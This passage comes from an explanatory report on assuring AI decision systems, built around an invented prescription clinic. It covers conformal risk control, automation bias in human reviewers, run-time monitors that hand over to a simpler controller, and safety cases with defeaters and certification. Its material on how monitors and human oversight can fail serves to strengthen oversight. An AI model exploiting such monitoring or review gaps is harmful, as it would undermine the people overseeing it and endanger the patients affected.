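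The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, in the sense that the next request could equally well have been any one of them. If only the mix of patients changes, and the clinic knows how it has changed, the clinic can correct for this by giving more weight to the calibration requests that resemble the new ones. Other changes are harder to correct. If 1 request in 1,000 were of a new and dangerous kind that the system confidently approved, the rate of dangerous approvals would rise to more than ten times the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a limit on how high the average rate can rise, but the limit grows with the number of calibration cases. With 9,999 of them, each differing from new requests by a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the limit reaches 100% and is uninformative.

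A confident error causes problems even when the calibration set includes it. If one of the set's 9,999 requests resembled the naproxen case and scored 0.997, the clinic would have to set its threshold above 0.997 and refer almost every request to a person.

The method's guarantee also depends on how the clinic defines its target. Raising the threshold can't increase dangerous approvals as a share of all requests, but it can increase them as a share of approvals, and the original guarantee then fails. For example, if a stricter threshold refers 5,000 safe requests and leaves both dangerous ones among the remaining 5,000 approvals, the rate doubles from 2 in 10,000 approvals to 2 in 5,000. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to algorithms whose choice of threshold is stable enough.

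Some referral is unavoidable however good the score is. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum. A system that would be wrong on a fraction μ of cases if it answered them all, and may be wrong on at most a fraction α of those it does answer, must decline at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of all cases. A large model with a 24% error rate on one language task must decline at least 15.6% of cases to bring its error rate down to 10%, and a smaller one with a 42% error rate must decline at least 35.6%. The clinic's minimum is only about 1%, because about 1% of its requests are dangerous, but it refers 16% because its score ranks requests imperfectly.

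All these calculations count a referred request as safe. *READY or Not* (2026), which concerns AI agents in business, objects that a referral rate does not measure what happens to the referred cases. The theorem behind conformal risk control requires that the most cautious setting meet the target, and for the clinic that setting sends every request to a pharmacist. If the pharmacists make too many mistakes, the guarantee covers only the AI system's approvals, not the whole process.

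### What happens when a person decides

The clinic's pharmacists might receive 40,000 requests a year, some referred by the AI system and others stopped by fixed rules. Many of the dangerous requests carry a warning that names the problem. Suppose the pharmacists catch all of those, but another 200 are dangerous in ways that only a careful reader would notice. If the pharmacists miss 15% of these, they approve 30 dangerous requests. The managers had allowed only 4 for pharmacists' mistakes, and 30 exceeds even the total yearly budget of 20, before counting any dangerous approvals by the AI system.

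To stay within 4 a year, the pharmacists could miss no more than 2% of the 200. If the clinic planted 149 realistic cases and the pharmacists caught them all, it could be 95% confident that their miss rate was no higher than that. If two pharmacists reviewed each request separately and either could refuse it, each could miss 15% and only 4 or 5 a year would get through, provided their misses were independent.

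Reviewers' mistakes also affect which cases are worth referring. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) includes the cost of review and the reviewer's error rate in the threshold for referral. In a simple version, a review is worthwhile if the probability of danger exceeds c / (C(1 − e)), where c is the cost of the review, C the cost of a dangerous approval and e the reviewer's miss rate. With invented costs of £10 and £20,000, and a miss rate of 15%, the clinic should refer requests with more than about a 1 in 1,700 chance of being dangerous. If the pharmacists missed half of the dangerous requests, the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000. However, a clinic with a fixed limit on harm can't respond to poor reviewers by approving more requests without review.

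In some processes, a person confirms every AI decision instead of deciding only the doubtful cases. This raises concerns about automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 doctors and final-year medical students classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The system's accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten trials to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%.

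Participants who had the AI's help corrected some of its errors, but in the last three blocks they did worse than people working without help. In the first block, they did worse than the AI system alone. Afterwards, only 12.5% mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked about changes. Half the participants had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer. The researchers expected this to help, but in the last block this group scored 52%, against 65% for the others. Participants' confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the system. These percentages may not apply in a hospital, where a real fault would probably be subtler than a fall to 0% and doctors would have more information about the patient.

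Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem either. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's advice, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Doctors in that group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 points after adjustment.

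Experience partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. But the readers first saw ten correct suggestions, meant to build trust, and then 12 of the 40 test suggestions were wrong, so this was a harsher test than using most real products would be.

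Other evidence suggests a smaller effect. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks similar to their usual work, the bias was much weaker or absent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, AI advice improved performance overall, but clear automation bias occurred in about 7% of cases. The two trials with doctors show that expertise is not enough to prevent it. The clinic cannot assume that its own miss rate would match the rate in any of these experiments, and even at 7% it would miss 14 of its 200 hard cases.

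The clinic's design avoids part of this problem, because the pharmacists receive referred requests without a suggested answer. But a referral can also influence them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with acute breathing failure, which can have several causes at once. Each clinician first worked alone. Some then saw all the AI's predictions. Others saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of each prediction that was likely to be wrong.

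| On the conditions with unreliable predictions | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the AI's predictions | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With those predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding bad advice prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than when they worked alone. When the AI gave no advice about a condition, they may have assumed that the patient did not have it, even though they had all confirmed in writing that a lack of advice did not mean this. The effect appeared mainly among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice. The clinic could create the same problem by approving four of a patient's medicines and referring the fifth. A pharmacist might assume that the AI system had found nothing else wrong in the file.

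### Making review more reliable

Reviewers are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because a vote amplifies whichever answer is more common. The clinic's 200 hard cases make up only 0.5% of its referrals. Its pharmacists are experts and may do far better than students, but if rarity makes them all inclined to say yes, a second pharmacist will add less than the independence calculation suggests.

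Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. Throughout, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells, but the researchers varied that share among the practice images, for which people learned the right answer. Raising it from 20% to 50% reduced misses. The researchers also got better results by asking for a probability instead of a yes or no, then correcting the probabilities using the cases with known answers. The clinic could add practice cases, half of them dangerous, to the pharmacists' queue and give the answer straight after each decision.

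Warnings about particular cases can help as well. In a follow-up to the trial in Pakistan, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases, three with faulty advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial did not separate the effect of the light from that of the accuracy figure. Models often make the same mistakes, so the light might be green for some of the errors that matter most.

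Explaining how a system works may do little to help people catch its errors. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's wrong recommendations about 57% of the time, and making the aid more transparent produced no significant improvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's errors when a correction took extra work. If a pharmacist can approve a request with one click but has to write a paragraph to refuse it, the clinic should change the form so that refusing takes no more work than approving.

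The clinic also shouldn't expect individual pharmacists to notice that the AI system has broken down. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to notice, because they can monitor results across many patients. A sudden fall in referrals at all the clinics would be obvious on a chart, but a pharmacist who sees only referred requests might assume that fewer requests had come in that morning.

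### Switching to a simpler controller

In run-time assurance, a monitor switches from a complex controller to a simpler, verified one before the system becomes unsafe. The monitor only has to check whether the simpler controller could still take over in time, not whether the complex one is making good decisions.

For example, a warehouse vehicle travels at 2 m/s under the control of a learned system, and its simpler controller only brakes, at 2 m/s². The monitor checks the distance ahead every 0.1 s, and the brakes take 0.2 s to respond. The vehicle could cover 0.6 m before it begins to slow and another 1 m before it stops, so the monitor must switch to the simpler controller while the nearest obstacle is at least 1.6 m away. If the distance reading can be wrong by 0.2 m, the limit becomes 1.8 m. The vehicle will then not drive into a stationary obstacle, however badly the learned system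 steers, provided that the monitor detects the obstacle and the brakes work.

Adelard's 2026 report for the nuclear regulator adapts this architecture to AI. It describes monitors for the system's inputs, internal state and outputs, similar to the guards in the firm's earlier templates. It also distinguishes three regions of operation, shown here with examples from the clinic.

| Region | Meaning | Example from the invented clinic |
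|---|---|---|
| Operational envelope | The conditions in which the owners expect to use the system | Adults' requests for the 60 permitted medicines, with every data feed working |
| Effective region | The conditions in which the developers know the system works well | The kinds of request on which the AI system met its test limits |
| Safe region | The conditions in which the system remains safe | Any conditions in which the checks and pharmacists keep dangerous approvals within the limit |

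The operational envelope should lie inside both the effective region and the safe region. A system that leaves the effective region may still be safe. For example, if the newly acquired practice's abbreviations confused the AI system, it might refer 70% of that practice's requests to the pharmacists, who could catch the dangerous ones. But as their queue grew, they might start to hurry, and the process would then leave the safe region too. Adelard therefore wants monitors to intervene when either effectiveness or safety is lost. A count of referrals from each practice would show the problem on the first day.

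The real boundaries are less clear-cut than this, because a learned model can fail on an isolated input well inside its effective region. Tight limits make a system easier to monitor but reduce the benefit of using AI. Owners can sometimes change the system's surroundings instead. Adelard gives the example of installing lights so that a camera always has a clear view. Similarly, the clinic could ask hospitals to send their letters as text.

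Providing the simpler controller is difficult. A vehicle can fall back on braking, but no ordinary program could decide all the clinic's requests. Adelard expects most AI systems will have to hand over to a person.

### When stopping also does harm

In SACE's seventh stage, developers define a minimum risk strategy, which sets out how a system should behave outside its operating context. Often the system should try to return to that context. A submersible that has sunk too deep, for example, should rise. A satellite that loses contact with the ground enters a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the Earth and listens for commands. For other systems, the obvious action may be wrong. A drone that has been blown out to sea, for instance, should not land immediately.

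Handing over to a person takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers needed about 35 seconds to steer an automated car steadily after taking over. At 30 m/s, the car would travel more than a kilometre in that time. People are also poor at monitoring a system that rarely requires intervention. They lose skill through lack of practice, yet they are most likely to have to take over when conditions are difficult. They may also take over from a system that was behaving safely. If nobody is ready to take control, the safest option may be for the system to keep operating.

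The clinic doesn't have enough pharmacists to take over all the work if the AI system stops. It receives about 800 requests each working day, and its pharmacists normally handle 160 of them. Without the system, the queue would grow by 640 a day. After three days it would hold 1,920 requests, and a patient who joined it then would wait another 12 working days. For someone who needs tablets to prevent seizures, that delay could be more dangerous than a mistaken approval.

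A total stop may therefore be the wrong response to a moderate fault. Suppose an update raises the rate of dangerous approvals to 1 in 1,000, ten times the target. Over one more day, the AI system would make about one dangerous approval. Stopping it for that day would delay 640 patients, and if 1% of them were about to run out of something essential, about six would be at risk. The managers might reasonably keep the system running for a few hours while they found out which medicines the fault affected, then stop approvals only for those. They could not justify continuing for a month, which would use up nearly the whole year's budget. They need to agree on such limits in advance, because during a fault they will seldom know the true rate of dangerous approvals.

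If the AI system has to stop completely, the software can sort the queue by how soon each patient will run out of medicine and how dangerous a gap in treatment would be. If 40 of each day's 800 requests are urgent, the pharmacists have time to decide them the same day. Patients with two weeks' tablets left can wait through a short stoppage.

The clinic could also build a simple controller for emergencies, an ordinary program that issues a seven-day supply of certain medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. It would issue one only if the patient had taken the same dose for a year and no document had been added to the file in three months. Engineers could verify that the program follows these rules, and the seven-day supply limits the harm if the rules are wrong. But a hospital might have stopped the medicine too recently for the file to show it, so some of these emergency supplies could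 be dangerous approvals, and the clinic would have to count them against its limit of 20.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that the people who decide which risks are acceptable are often not the ones who bear them. Patients with epilepsy and patients on anticoagulants could reasonably disagree about when the clinic should stop, so the managers should record their reasons and consult both groups.

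SACE also requires evidence that the strategy works, including the transitions into and out of normal operation. The AI system must never resume approvals while the fault remains, even if someone restarts a server. The clinic could rehearse by switching the AI system off on a planned morning with extra pharmacists on duty, then checking whether every urgent request received a decision that day.

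## Putting the evidence into an argument and trying to break it

The invented clinic now has test results, catch rates for its checks and a rehearsed plan for stopping. A manager who read all of it would still have to work out whether it shows there will be fewer than 20 dangerous approvals a year. In a safety case, developers write that reasoning down so that other people can look for faults in it.

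British nuclear operators adopted safety cases in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues link this to a change in regulation, in which the regulator began to set goals and left operators, who knew their plant best, to show how they would meet them. Britain's offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, its railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham rail disaster, and, most recently, its high-rise housing sector after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017.

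Prose turned out to be a poor way to present these arguments. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) traces the demand for structured notations to substandard safety documents at Clapham and Piper Alpha. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) mentions that an air traffic control case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. In a document that long, a reader can easily lose track of which test supports which claim.

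The two main notations build on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of argument, in which a claim rests on evidence and on a reason why the evidence supports it. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), the more widely used of the two, a claim is a "goal" in a rectangle, the reasoning is a "strategy" in a parallelogram, and a piece of evidence is a "solution" in a circle. Other boxes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. A hollow diamond under a goal means nobody has supported it yet.

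### A small safety case for the clinic

This case follows GSN. All the results in it are invented.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal, G1 | The process makes fewer than 1 dangerous approval in 10,000 requests. |
| Context | Adults who are not pregnant request any of 60 permitted medicines. The AI system is the version that the clinic tested in March. |
| Assumptions | Of 200,000 requests a year, 2,000 are dangerous and reach the AI system with the relevant facts. Another 70 are dangerous because of a fact found only in a scanned letter. Among the referred requests, 200 are dangerous in ways that are hard to spot. |
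| Strategy | Divide the yearly limit among the three ways in which a dangerous approval can happen (8 + 7 + 4 = 19). |
| Justification | The hazard analysis found no fourth way. |
| Goal G2 | The AI system approves at most 8 of the 2,000. |
| Solution for G2 | In a test, it referred all of 748 dangerous requests. |
| Goal G3 | At most 7 of the 70 get through, because a program searches the letters for risky medicines and stops the request. |
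| Solution for G3 | The program stopped all of 29 requests for which testers had planted a letter. |
| Goal G4 | Pharmacists approve at most 4 of the 200. |
| Solution for G4 | They caught all of 149 planted cases. |

Each test is just long enough to support its goal with 95% confidence. A full case would also need goals for delays, for particular groups of patients and for stopping safely.

The claims-arguments-evidence form (CAE) has much the same structure. Goals become claims, the strategy becomes an argument, and the justification becomes a "side claim" that explains why the sub-claims are enough. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes a stricter version, Assurance 2.0, which sorts the steps of an argument into five kinds. Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "safe" becomes "fewer than 1 in 10,000".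 Decomposition splits a claim into parts, calculation supports it with arithmetic, and evidence incorporation ties it to a result. Substitution replaces a claim with an equivalent or more useful one. Sorting the clinic's steps this way shows that its case makes an unstated substitution by treating 748 test requests as equivalent to real ones.

### Attacking the case

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or its evidence insufficient. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

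An undermining defeater for G2 is that the test requests may not represent the real ones. Suppose pharmacists made most of the 748 test requests by adding a second medicine to a real patient's list. The danger appears in the typed notes in only 75 of them, compared with 40% of real dangerous requests. Referring all 75 shows only that the system approves fewer than about 3.9% of such requests. The clinic receives 800 of these a year, so the system could be approving as many as 31. To answer this defeater, the clinic has to test a new set of 748 with the right mix, and the system has to refer them all. Even then, the new requests could be easier than real ones in some way that nobody measured. Herd and Burton's discounting quantifies such doubts, but it is too severe to be much use at rates this low.

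The defeater for G3 is that the letter search and the AI system share a cause of error, because both depend on a clerk filing each letter under the right patient. The testers put their 29 planted letters straight into the right files, so their test could not have revealed a filing problem. The clinic therefore compares a hospital's list of 1,000 letters with its own files and finds that 30 are missing. At that rate, the search would miss about 2 of the 70 dangerous requests a year. The test supports a catch rate of only 90% for the rest, which could let through almost 7 more. The total of 9 exceeds the allowance of 7, so the defeater succeeds and G3 loses its support. The clinic can restore that support with a longer test. If the program stops all of 59 new planted cases, its catch rate is at least 95% with the same confidence, and the expected total falls to 5 or 6.

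A third defeater is that the model has changed since March. The letter search is a separate program, so its results still hold, but the clinic must repeat the test for G2. It should also check whether the new version refers a different mix of requests to the pharmacists, which could affect G4. If the clinic runs its own model, its software can block any version not named in the case. A clinic that rents a general-purpose model has less control, because the supplier may update it without notice. The clinic could check the model by submitting the same 50 dangerous requests every morning. But a version that wrongly approved 1 in 100 dangerous requests would have about a 60% chance of passing, and would make 20 dangerous approvals a year by that route alone.

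The last defeater undercuts the strategy. The clinic's proposed program for emergency supplies is a fourth way a dangerous prescription could be issued, and the other three already use up the allowance. G1 could therefore be false even if G2, G3 and G4 are all true. The managers could answer this by leaving the program out of the first release and saying so in the context. Pharmacists would then have to handle every urgent request during a stoppage.

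### How Assurance 2.0 treats defeaters and confidence

GSN has an extension that lets a reviewer draw a challenge to any part of a case and mark that part as defeated. Bloomfield and Rushby made the search for such challenges, called defeaters, central to the method in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains that they did this because a traditional case relies on human judgement, which is prone to confirmation bias.

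Each defeater gets its own argument, with evidence for or against it. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the team must refute the defeater or, if it holds, change the argument or the system. The case is incomplete until the team has dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The clinic's managers would therefore have to name and accept the unmeasured differences between test and real requests and, if they rent a model, the chance that the provider updates it without telling them.

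SRI, where Rushby works, distinguishes exact defeaters from exploratory ones. An exact defeater is the negation of a claim, so refuting it supports the claim. "The AI system approves more than 8 of the 2,000" is an exact defeater of G2. "Clerks may misfile letters" is an exploratory defeater of G3. Refuting it removes one worry about G3 but does not establish G3. The team can leave a refuted defeater in the case as commentary so that the next reviewer doesn't have to think of it again.

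Confidence is harder to handle. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes an older proposal to report how many defeaters the team has resolved, as "x out of y". A team could score 9 out of 10 by answering nine trivial objections and leaving the one that matters. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) look instead at logical soundness, probability, the results of sceptical examination and the residual risks. They aim for "indefeasible" confidence, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement. The clinic could hardly claim that, since researchers might later report a new drug interaction.

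A diagram also does not show how the probabilities of claims combine. If an assessor thinks G2, G3 and G4 are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86% if they are independent. If they are not, it could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a method that accounts for how far sub-claims depend on one another.

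Chen and colleagues find that Assurance 2.0 is still weak on measuring confidence and managing residual doubts, and that it has no standard way to make sure a case covers everything relevant. They propose reviewing each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. Such a checklist might have led someone at the clinic to ask about the emergency program earlier.

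### Waymo's column for counter-arguments

Waymo writes its safety case as tables in ordinary language. It chose tables over diagrams so that its staff would find the case easier to use and maintain, according to *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). Each acceptance criterion has two sub-claims: that the criterion is reasonable, and that a particular method gives credible evidence that the cars meet it.

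Each row of the table has columns for context, argument and evidence. Waymo added two more columns to combat confirmation bias. One is for the argument's limitations. In the other, the writers have to name alternatives to their approach and explain why they rejected them.

In a row like this for G2, the clinic could give as the limitation that pharmacists constructed most of the test requests. The alternative would be a random sample of real requests, which the clinic rejected because finding enough dangerous ones would take the pharmacists too long. A reader can then judge whether saving that work was worth the doubt it created. The alternatives column has a narrower purpose than a defeater, though, because it mainly records choices the writers have already defended. An objection they cannot answer belongs under limitations, where it may attract less attention.

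Waymo also divides the work of writing and checking the case. Safety experts who did not develop the company's test methods lead the writing, the owners of those methods check that the case describes them correctly, and a third reviewer looks for bias, but all of them work inside the company. Favarò and colleagues published the approach but not the case itself, so outsiders cannot see how strong the counter-arguments are. They also acknowledge that the quality of the argument does not show how good the driving system is. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) described twelve criteria it uses to decide on a release and noted that the industry had no consensus on how to build a safety case.

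### Templates for general-purpose AI

If the clinic used a general-purpose model, its case would need an argument about that model too. The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues (short for "balanced, integrated and grounded") has a place for this among its four linked modules. The ethical module covers who benefits from the system, who bears the risk and whether the trade-off is fair. It rests on a module about the whole system, which follows the SACE guidance. The two modules below that are about the models, one for models trained for a single purpose and the other for general-purpose models.

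In the general-purpose module, developers argue for each worrying capability either that the model cannot use it to cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk enough. Habli and colleagues adapted this approach from earlier work on advanced AI and say that such arguments have yet to face independent scrutiny. The module by itself would also do little to show that the clinic's system is safe, since a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still approve naproxen for a patient who should not take it. The BIG argument therefore ties claims about capabilities to a particular system and setting.

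A customer would struggle to complete much of this module. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, point out that developers of the most advanced models do not currently supply safety cases that customers could build into their own. The clinic would have to draw a hollow diamond there and rely more on its own tests and checks.

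For *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies, classified the claims, arguments and evidence that make up a safety case, and built templates and four reusable patterns. The patterns address problems that conventional cases seldom faced in this form: developers discover what a model can do only after training it, there are no agreed right answers, the model keeps changing, or a decision depends on a threshold. When there are no agreed right answers, a case may argue that the new system is no worse than the old one. The clinic could use that pattern, but its estimate of the pharmacists' earlier performance is uncertain.

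The BIG argument is the better guide to what a whole safety case must connect, while the 2026 framework gives more help with writing each part. Neither guarantees that the writer has thought of every hazard, and a ready-made structure makes it easier to write a complete-looking case without much thought.

### Do safety cases make anything safer?

The best-known warning about this is the Nimrod Review of 2009, which followed the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. Habli and colleagues cite it for the risk that a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that contributes little to safety. This could easily happen at the clinic. If the managers had already announced a launch date, they might ask a junior colleague to fill in the table. He could copy in the figures 748, 29 and 149 without asking where the test cases came from, and the resulting safety case would look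 the same as one that people had argued over for weeks.

Leveson's deeper objection, summarised by Favarò and colleagues, is that the tree structure and the separation of its claims can encourage confirmation bias. People may also assemble a case after the work is over and include only the favourable parts. The clinic's case shows the trouble with separate claims, because no line in its tree connects G2 and G4. If the AI system refers more borderline requests, G2 becomes easier to meet, but the pharmacists' queue grows, they hurry, and G4 becomes harder to meet.

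Critics also complain that there is no robust evidence that regulating through safety cases works. Habli and colleagues accept that industries have adopted safety cases because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence of their value. Such evidence would be hard to collect because serious accidents are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases after a disaster usually changes other things at the same time.

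Habli and colleagues reply that the benefit comes from a habit of thinking about safety openly and early, and that paperwork without this habit is a misuse of the method. This is plausible but hard to test, because a defender of the method could blame any failure on the lack of this habit. The scoring method in *Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, 2026) is easier to check. Assessors score each claim on whether a written process supports it and, separately, on whether people have applied that process. They also score the state of each piece of evidence.

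Working through the argument has changed some designs. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended treatment for sepsis. Sudden large changes in the dose of one drug can cause dangerous swings in blood pressure, and the model recommended such changes in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. Guided by AMLAS, the developers traced this hazard to the training procedure and changed the procedure, which reduced the figure to 8%. The example is a good reason to connect training to hazards, although a team could do that without writing a safety case. Assurance 2.0 and Waymo's extra columns address Leveson's criticism more directly, because they require people to look for what is wrong. They would be more convincing if someone had measured how many more faults reviewers find that way.

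### Cases that AI writes or reviews

A large case can take months to write and review by hand, so researchers have tried giving some of the work to language models. Suggesting defeaters is a promising task because a poor suggestion wastes only a few minutes of a reviewer's time. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, studied 171 AI-written defeaters for two industrial cases, a car's adaptive cruise control and the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. One defeater was that the collider's case relied entirely on a single monitoring system to detect dangerous beam loss.

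Two experts had scored how well each defeater identified the flaw, its location in the case and the reason it mattered. They often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, never exceeded 0.442. The experts gave matching scores for the reasons in 42 of 75 cruise-control defeaters, which is no better than chance. Rohlinger and colleagues then trained an automatic grader on the defeaters where the experts did agree. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 means a perfect match with the experts' scores. Because the grader was trained to reproduce those scores, it cannot be used to settle which expert was right when they differed. A defeater can also score well because it is clear and specific, even if it is false.

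Reviewing a whole case is harder, and a model that wrongly finds no problems does more damage than one that raises a silly objection. Yu and colleagues had four models review four published cases. The models judged whether a reader could follow the argument, whether it obeyed the notation, whether it was expressed fully enough and whether it survived criticism. The study used three styles of instruction and ran each five times, producing 960 reviews. The models' average ratings were fairly similar, but in 9 of 12 comparisons they agreed on individual ratings less than chance would predict.

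Some reviews were useful. In the case for an infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 flagged an unsupported claim that overinfusion had been dealt with. However, all the models sometimes produced false details, such as references to parts of a case that did not exist, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably produce fewer false details. Better models may not remove the disagreement, though, since Rohlinger's two experts could not agree about quality either.

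For decades, a good safety case was a sign that its writers understood the system. A language model can now produce a fluent case that nobody understands, and more capable models would make this problem worse. Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, warns of a future in which automation "merely industrializes persuasive paperwork". People also tend to overestimate how well they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step. Reviewers who receive a finished case may miss things they would have discovered by working through the argument themselves. For example, a model could write a persuasive page about the clinic's letter search, and reviewers might not think to ask what happens to a misfiled letter.

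Bloomfield suggests testing reviewers by giving them a plausible but flawed argument, or by asking them to defend the case without AI assistance. Barrett and colleagues have developed this idea into a written statement in which the decision maker claims to understand the case well enough to decide. The decision maker must show that they can explain the case, reason with it, predict from it, challenge it and revise it, and must list what they do not understand and whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues worked out tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on real decision makers.

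For the clinic, one such test might be to ask a manager how doubling the number of dangerous requests would affect the case. A manager who understood the case would see that testing on 748 requests would no longer be enough to support G2, while one who had only read the summary might answer that the AI system had passed its test and would be fine.

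## Independent assessment and certification

A manager who understands the clinic's safety case may still want the launch too much to judge it fairly. Organisations usually address this by having an outside assessor examine the case and often issue a certificate. Patients, buyers and insurers who could never read the evidence can then rely on the assessor's verdict. How much they learn from it depends on what the assessor examined, which is seldom clear from a certification logo on a website.

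### What a certificate can cover

An assessor can certify an organisation's management system, a product, or one deployment of a product.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, named people responsible for it, a method for assessing risks and effects on people, and a routine for finding and correcting its mistakes. Auditors read documents, interview staff and check a sample of records. The standard sets no limit on errors, so two clinics could hold the certificate even if one made ten times as many dangerous approvals as the other.

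| Subject of the certificate | What it would tell the invented clinic's patients | What it would leave unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Management system | The clinic has a method for finding and handling risks. | How often the outputs are wrong |
| Product | One version of the AI system met stated requirements on a set of test cases. | Whether it does as well with this clinic's records and staff |
| Deployment | The whole process met its requirements at this clinic when the assessor examined it. | Whether it still will after the model, staff or patients change |

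In the naproxen case, a management auditor could have passed the clinic, because it had a procedure for identifying hazards and had followed it. A product assessor who tested the AI system on complete files would have passed the system. Only someone who traced how information reaches the system at that clinic had much chance of noticing the unread hospital letters.

A company can have a certified management system and still sell an unsafe product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years, although the German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved its quality system. TÜV Rheinland visited the company's premises eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and never tested the implants or inspected the business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that certifiers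 had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on signs of a problem. An honest company's products can also differ from what its procedures specify without the company knowing.

### Who assesses, who pays and what they can see

Some assessors are government agencies, but many are private firms, which accreditation bodies check in turn. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) confirms that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. When the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for firms that certify against ISO/IEC 42001.

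The company under assessment usually pays the assessor and often chooses it, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient. Even if every assessor is honest, a company can try several and report only a pass. If each of five assessors independently has a 10% chance of passing an unsafe system, a company that tries all five has a 41% chance of getting it certified. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the assessor or by requiring companies to disclose every assessment they begin.

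Assessors also differ in what they can see. The roadmap describes a range from reading documents to "white box" access, which means access to the system's inner workings. An assessor given only the clinic's written safety case could check its arithmetic. An assessor who also had the 748 test requests could discover that pharmacists had made most of them by adding a medicine to somebody's list. The assessor would need to use the live software and compare the clinic's files with a hospital's to find out whether the letter search misses misfiled letters.

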